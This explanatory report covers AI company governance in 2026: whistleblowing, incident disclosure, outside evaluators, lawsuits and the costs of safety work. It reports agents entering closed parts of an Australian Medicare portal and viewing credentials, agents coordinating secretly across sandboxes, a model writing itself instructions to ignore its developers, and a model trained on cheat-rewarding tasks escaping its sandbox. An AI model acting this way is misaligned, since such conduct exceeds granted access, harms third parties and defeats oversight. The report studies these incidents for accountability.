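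Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the person who used it, quarterly summaries for officers and directors, and a yearly written notice of staff rights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The quarterly summaries could matter most, because they bring concerns to directors even when Compliance has decided not to escalate them. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly summaries or the yearly notice, though the company may provide them in practice.

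An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover legal fees. Outsiders can't easily judge how much staff used these protections in 2026, because most reports are confidential. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals every year. A low total could mean that staff had little to report or that they were afraid to report.

The best-known warning of the year came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. Several former employees of AI companies then spoke about their own departures, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. A hotline is poorly suited to a concern like Coxon's, which is about the direction of the whole industry rather than one company's breach of a rule.

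### Near misses and the example of aviation

Many useful warnings are reports of mistakes that did no harm this time, rather than accusations against anyone. The person who knows most about such a mistake may be the one who made it.

In December 1974, an airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting system. It handed the system to NASA in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences.

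Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to report hazards and errors, such as flying at the wrong altitude or mishearing an instruction. Aviation specialists read the reports and may phone the sender for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person and send back the part of the form with the name on it. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA puts the anonymised reports in a public database and publishes a selection in a monthly newsletter, so a crew at one airline can learn from a mistake at another.

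The FAA does not normally fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional breach of the rules if they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI that is "anonymous, no-fault" and focused on systemic problems. The aviation system is confidential rather than anonymous, since the specialists know the sender's name at first and can ask questions. They could not ask those questions if nobody ever gave a name.

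Such a system might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. The team that saw agents in late May leaving messages for one another could have filed a report, and so could the on-call staff who let a hacking test continue on 27 June. Someone who read both reports would have been more likely to realise that agents in separate sandboxes were working together.

An AI company could not simply copy the aviation system. Pilots worry about the regulator, which can promise leniency, whereas AI engineers worry mainly about their employer. The company itself would therefore have to promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly. Anonymity is also harder to protect because far fewer people are involved. Removing the name from a report hides one pilot among many thousands, but it may not hide one of the 20 people who worked on a particular training run.

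Published reports could also give away trade secrets or show attackers where a sandbox is weak. One solution would be to send the full report to a trusted outside body and a less detailed version to other companies. That body would need to be like NASA in having technical knowledge but no power to punish. Few organisations outside the companies understand frontier training well enough to fill this role.

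AI companies have one advantage because their systems already record most of what an agent does. Monitors can find a model's near misses in those records without waiting for someone to report them. Staff reports would be most valuable for what the records leave out, such as why someone dismissed an alert.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI also had to decide when to tell outsiders what its agents had done. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased model got into non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, a Portuguese news report, the model's task was to find out how much public money was spent on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble getting the figures, the model entered closed parts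 of the system, ran commands, looked at internal files and login credentials, and saved files of its own.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed medical records or data about individual patients. But credentials are also sensitive, because anyone who has seen them may be able to use them.

OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The company found it while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Without the Hugging Face breach, it might not have looked. The Australian breach went unnoticed at OpenAI for 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August the company found it. The Australians had not noticed it either, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,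 agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI chose the second delay, of between 10 and 40 days. Kwon told the hearing, held in Sydney on 6 October, that the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before it contacted those affected. He said it had not gone to ministers because "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts (quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). They emailed a publicly listed address. In the quoted remark, Kwon does not identify who made the decision or say whether anybody objected.

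The victim often has facts that the company needs, such as server logs, and cannot change exposed passwords until it knows they are exposed. Telling it before the facts are clear does risk a false alarm, which would waste the victim's time and embarrass the company. At the hearing, Kwon apologised, called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

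The Australian public had to wait longer still. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches in late September, about two weeks after the email.

OpenAI now says it will notify those affected before it fully understands an incident. Shortly before the hearing, it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited this speed to the company's live monitoring of models in training. Two days instead of 84 is a large improvement, although it is only one case and came when Australian politicians were watching closely.

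Older incidents may still emerge. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data from its agents' tests, going back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

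Six days after the email to Australia, OpenAI, under pressure, published rules for publicly disclosing its models' misbehaviour. In spring 2026, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. People at the company knew but chose not to disclose it, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

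OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that an incident can qualify without causing harm or forming part of a pattern. The wiki takeover therefore seems to qualify.

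Any OpenAI employee may flag a possible safety incident. The safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, take longer and have no fixed deadline. OpenAI may issue an early notice about them, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a report sets out what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the problem.

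OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, models had uploaded files to public websites in October and January to cite them or search for an image. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May and disclosed it 114 days later. In the most recent case, an unreleased model had written instructions to itself to ignore its developers, and OpenAI disclosed this 38 days after discovering it. The new deadlines would clearly shorten both delays. OpenAI warned that the six cases were not a full account and did not show how often models misbehave. Mint reports that California's lawsuit against the company, filed in November, refers to at least 80 incidents.

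The framework is weakest for the most serious incidents. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slowest track. The Medicare breach, which also involved another organisation, would probably have gone there too. An employee who thinks the company should publish a case can appeal to senior leadership, but nobody outside OpenAI takes part in the decision. Senior leaders have the most to lose from an embarrassing report, which lawyers could also use against the company in court.

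### How the framework compares with the law

| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Unauthorised actions, evasion of oversight or unapproved coordination, even without harm | The public | 6 or 12 business days, and none for complex cases |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as theft of weights or a loss of control that injures or kills someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
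| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for the other harms |

The Californian duties in the table come from The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and the European ones from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's framework covers far more behaviour than either set of duties and commits OpenAI to disclosing it publicly. But OpenAI can change the framework or miss its deadlines without penalty, whereas a large developer that fails to report under SB 53 faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI also gives itself more time to report more dangerous incidents,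 which the law requires developers to report sooner.

Companies have some discretion even under the law, because they are the first to judge whether it applies. OpenAI's incident response plan covers potential incidents that it learns of through its monitors, staff, users, regulators or the press. The company assesses how serious each one is, then decides whether it must report it.

Neither legal deadline would necessarily have helped Australia much. SB 53 probably did not apply to the Medicare breach, since nobody was hurt and the model's weights stayed where they were. Under a similar 15-day deadline, OpenAI's email on 10 September would have been on time if the company discovered the breach on or after 26 August. Under a five-day deadline, the email would have been late for any discovery date in August. Both deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so only better monitoring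 could have shortened the first and longer delay, before OpenAI discovered the breach.

Legislators may widen companies' duties. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, said it was a mistake to choose a narrower law that did not cover the Hugging Face breach (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Australia is considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI would support such a rule because it would set "clear expectations". Kwon also said the company should have consulted more people when it drew up its own standard.

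## Grades, outside evaluators and the courts

A company that chooses which incidents to disclose influences how outsiders judge it. They can check its account by reading what it publishes, working inside it with its permission, or using the law to make it hand over evidence.

A reader of OpenAI's published policies could not have known that the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face breach ran without monitors the company used elsewhere. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have found this out quickly, but only if the company had let outsiders examine those tests. A state attorney general can demand logs and emails without the company's consent, but seldom has grounds to do so until something has gone wrong.

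### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Six academics and the head of an advocacy group graded nine AI companies for the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using a survey it sent to the companies and published material such as research papers and model documentation. The seven reviewers graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

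| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Governance grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

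The letter grades can mislead when a score is close to a cutoff. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they have the four lowest scores. Companies with poor practices may be less willing to answer, but not answering also lowers a score, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and reviewers have less evidence about companies that do not take part.

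Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the other covers the company's structure and mandate. Anthropic's B is therefore a poor guide to how well the company contains its models or protects their weights. The reviewers did consider conduct that had become public. For example, they thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism. They advised OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They told Google DeepMind to make clear who has the authority to decide, because they could not tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' consent.

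A company that considers catastrophic risk exaggerated could fairly object that the index partly grades its opinions. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. The reviewers also criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI. But Mistral's score also reflected its failure to publish a full safety framework and its models' poor results on safety benchmarks.

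### The study of 12 safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) examined the narrower question of what a company's safety framework commits it to do. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they quoted any relevant passage and explained their reasoning, so a reader who disagrees can look up the passage. The index is harder to check in this way because the institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

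Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role like chief risk officer in any detail.

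Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. The difference was largest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. They suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while researchers are still developing ways to analyse the risks of frontier AI. If so, companies could improve their governance scores without waiting for new research.

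Anthropic came first in both assessments, with 62% of the maximum score in the index and 34% in the study of frameworks. The index also covers research, benchmarks and openness, but Anthropic received a B− even for safety frameworks alone. Most of the difference probably comes from the standards applied. Stelling and colleagues expected roughly what they would expect of a nuclear operator, whereas the institute's reviewers relied more on their own judgement. Anthropic also rewrote its framework between the two assessments. Neither score therefore means much by itself, but both assessments identify particular gaps that a company could close.

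### Whether the grades measure practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. They also checked only whether a commitment was present and did not assess its quality.

The index is more ambitious. Its risk assessment area is meant to cover tests that companies have carried out, not just promised. However, 14 of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks or information sharing, so they mainly measure what companies write down. Another four are benchmarks of model behaviour. Many of the rest concern conduct, but the reviewers could see it only through published material, news reports and the companies' own answers.

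OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. By 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, an internal team had already seen agents reach the internet during training, and OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover of a German wiki that spring. The reviewers could not take account of either incident. Their grade may have been a fair judgement of the tests OpenAI had described, but it did not reflect that the company was struggling to contain its models.

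A grade can also understate a company's precautions. DeepSeek may take precautions it has never published, so its F could mean that it does little or only that it reports little. Governments and customers still have reason to hold a company's silence against it, because they cannot rely on precautions they cannot check.

Published commitments can also have legal force. California can fine a large developer under SB 53 for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. This legal risk gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a company that says it "may consider" a pause does not break its commitment by continuing. Public grades create the opposite incentive if they reward specific commitments, but a bad grade harms a company less than a successful prosecution or lawsuit would.

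### Anthropic and Accenture

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside a company is comparable to an employee's. This access is meant to let someone independent see what published documents leave out. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies had already let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which confidential details could appear in the public one. Evaluators embedded in a company would rely less on what it chose to send them.

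Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their faults, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models in training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic also expects them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, which would make them a check on the organisation as well as its models. It admitted that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, which left open what Accenture could publish if it found something damaging.

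Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but thinks governments or a shared fund should provide the money in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would work for other developers.

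On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, an evaluator should meet three conditions:

- no frontier AI company owns or governs it
- it has no other significant commercial business with such companies
- it accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings

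Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, which planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that put customers off Claude could hurt its sales. This conflict of interest would remain even if Anthropic paid Accenture the same fee whatever it found.

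There is a practical case for hiring Accenture anyway. It is a large company that can recruit many evaluators, while most groups with experience testing frontier models are small. It also has a reputation to protect if it wants to sell evaluations to other AI companies, but those companies may prefer an evaluator that does not embarrass them.

The evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic was discussing a role for METR that METR would fund itself. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field has so few specialists that it will be hard to find evaluators who understand frontier models and have no connection with the people who build them.

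Control over a report's wording can matter as much as money. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

### OpenAI's four assessors

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors, under which the company would have time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how managers made a decision.

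OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
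| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | Samples of the model at different stages, records of its actions and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
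| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems |

Apollo's assessment is the most detailed. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days in total if they all work full time. The three investigators who examined the Hugging Face breach had six days on site, or 18 working days in total.

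Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These terms come from the announcements quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

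Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December and take no payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person and can refuse requests for further access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information.

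More seriously, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that another internal model behaved like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach, it could not tell the public.

The directors on the Safety and Security Committee will, however, receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access to them. This makes the directors less dependent on executives for information, but it does not ensure that they would act on a bad report.

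Goodfire's arrangement looks less like independent assessment. ITPro reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

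Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

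OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some caution about Slack is reasonable, because staff discuss research secrets there and every extra reader could leak them. But an outsider would be most likely to learn from Slack why people let the hacking test of 27 June continue. An evaluator who can talk only to approved staff about approved subjects is unlikely to find a problem the company has overlooked.

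Employees may also be afraid to speak. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. The public cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. All three criticised the new terms. One, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen assessors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more.

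In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

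The pilots also leave out most of what this kind of access could reveal about the organisation. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine models, tests and monitors, and may find serious faults in them, but they will not establish who can stop a training run or whether managers act on alerts. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

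Evaluators with limited access can still make important findings. A METR report from November 2026 described how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development, and NPR reports that it led to calls for regulation. No law required OpenAI to invite evaluators, and it could have avoided the embarrassment of a critical assessment by not inviting any.

### Voluntary audits and the Illinois law

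OpenAI said the pilots also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to use independent external auditors, among other measures, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that chose a lenient auditor, or gave a strict one little access, would face criticism but no penalty.

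The Illinois audits will become compulsory in 2028, unless federal law overrides the requirement first. But they will cover only a company's compliance with its own safety plan.

The findings of Stelling and colleagues suggest that such an audit could establish little if companies keep writing vague plans. xAI's framework provides only that the company "may" shut down a dangerous system, so an auditor could not report a breach if xAI left such a system running. If the framework required a shutdown within an hour of a defined kind of alert, the auditor could compare the times of alerts and shutdowns.

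An embedded evaluator can also criticise the plan itself, if the company has agreed to give the evaluator access. The strongest arrangement would legally require companies to admit auditors and to let them judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law requires both.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its four assessors. Transluce had published its agreement three days earlier, so the pilots were not a response to the suit. But OpenAI already knew the state was investigating it, because Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed it in September.

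The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the whole community, and violated a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. In such cases, courts can generally order a company to change its conduct, and the law on business practices also allows civil penalties.

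The state argues, in part, that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The public record gives this considerable support, since OpenAI resumed testing after several warnings. OpenAI could answer that the people who resumed the tests had not heard about the earlier escapes. It could also point out that it did not conclude until August that any of its models might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Neither answer would fully explain why it removed some safeguards without making sure its monitors were running.

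Bonta also blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This will be harder to prove, because structural secrecy could explain the missed warnings even if nobody had put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI had also withdrawn a long-running model from internal use before the breach, which a company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to do. To show that growth was the cause, the state would need evidence of how people made decisions, such as messages in which managers cited a launch date when refusing to delay a test.

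Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The complaint's figure, more than 80, is the number of losses of control that OpenAI itself had reported, not the number of confirmed attacks on other organisations. Such a count is a poor way to compare companies, because one that monitors its models closely and records every failure will have a higher total than one that does neither. If courts treated the number alone as proof of recklessness, companies would have a reason to monitor their models less closely.

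The Los Angeles Times quoted earlier statements by OpenAI rather than a response to the suit. The company had called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. It said it was strengthening its controls, further isolating its test environments and spending significantly more on stopping misaligned behaviour quickly. OpenAI came close to admitting that its safeguards had been inadequate, but it presented the attack mainly as a lesson about AI agents, while California attributes it to OpenAI's choices.

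A subpoena does not guarantee quick answers. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also opened an industry-wide investigation.

If California's case goes to trial, the state can question staff under oath, including those who let the June test continue. It can also test its allegation that OpenAI was slow to stop the training run behind the September escape. No court had ruled on the claims when the Los Angeles Times reported the suit, and a settlement could end the case before much of this evidence becomes public.

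## What organisational safety costs

Organisational safety mainly takes time, staff and computing power that a company could have used to build better models. OpenAI said in August 2026 that tightening security after the Hugging Face breach brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some precautions also conflict with each other. For example, limiting how many people know a secret reduces the number who can steal it, but it also leaves fewer people who can notice that something is wrong.

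### Speed

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused some of its training. Anthropic did the same after its models had broken into real systems during outside tests.

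| Company | What it paused in 2026 | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks in summer | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, from 20 September | Restarted on 1 October |
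| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Most reinforcement learning had restarted by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Not disclosed | Restarted by 31 August under new rules |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Due to start in January |

The pauses that began between July and September have largely ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported at the end of August that some high-risk tasks would stay paused until a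 person had reviewed them or a better detector was ready. In early December, only the delay to pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, was clearly still in effect.

Anthropic was slow to disclose that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. It disclosed its own pause twelve days after that report. The pause was probably still under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic made the claim about its safeguards.

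Neither company stopped releasing models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned.

A pause can set a company back by less time than the pause lasts, because staff can do other useful work in the meantime. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research while it delays pretraining, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects this to make up for some of the lost time.

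Anthropic's biggest known diversion of staff began before any of these pauses. In early April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for three months on average, Anthropic gave up about 37 engineer-years of product work, plus whatever its customers would have paid for the missing features.

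Heavy spending on security protects only the areas that a company thinks to cover. Anthropic's security effort did not prevent the breaches it disclosed in July, which happened in evaluations run by outside companies. Anthropic admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, especially external ones.

Clearer evidence supports another delay that spring. For about a month from April, Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks and scoring systems it used in reinforcement learning. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that rewarded cheating, and put these back only after fixing them. To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did nothing as serious in the same simulations. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can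 do real damage, but not how much the freeze prevented.

Monitoring is a permanent expense. OpenAI estimates that its new monitors use about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity they check. Monitoring the hacking tests in July would have been a small burden compared with a two-week pause in training, provided that somebody had acted on the alerts.

A company can also limit a pause to part of its work. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report, explains that staff can use Control Room to halt one research job without halting the rest. After the July breach, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first. Otherwise, the pause could have delayed the research needed to end it.

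### Counting safety staff

Critics often judge how much a company is willing to spend on safety by how many safety staff it employs. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people trying to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. She compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to the money spent making models more powerful.

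A count of a company's safety staff depends on who qualifies. An outsider might add up the members of teams with "safety" in their name, search job titles on networking sites, or list the people who have written safety papers. All three methods would probably miss an engineer who builds sandboxes, and the first would include a member of a safety team who spends most of the week preparing a product launch.

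In May 2024, the month the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned, OpenAI said that safety work had "always happened across" the company. If so, counting its safety teams underestimates its safety work. But when a company says safety work happens everywhere, outsiders have nothing to count, and the company can close a safety team without appearing to do less.

Anthropic's reassignment shows how much the total depends on the definition. If Olson's flight carried 300 people, the 150 engineers who moved weeks after her article would have raised the total by half. But some of them worked on reliability or privacy, and most teams were free to return to their old work within a few months. The changes Anthropic announced in November may last longer. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other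 employees were moving.

Companies would reveal more by regularly publishing how much working time and computing power they spend on each kind of safety work, using a fixed definition. These figures would still measure effort rather than results. Anthropic, for example, found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Hiring more reviewers would not have solved that problem if they had dismissed warnings just as readily.

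### Secrecy and scrutiny

Restricting access to a model protects it from thieves and careless employees. It also keeps out people who might notice a fault, including safety researchers, outside evaluators and employees who doubt that the model is safe.

Suppose 200 people have access to a project. Each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year and a 2% chance of noticing a hidden fault. The company can keep all 200, cut access to 20, or cut access to 20 and add ten dedicated reviewers, each with a 10% chance of finding the fault.

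| Who has access (hypothetical) | Chance of a leak | Chance that somebody notices the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 200 staff | 18% | 98% |
| 20 staff | 2% | 33% |
| 20 staff and 10 reviewers | 3% | 77% |

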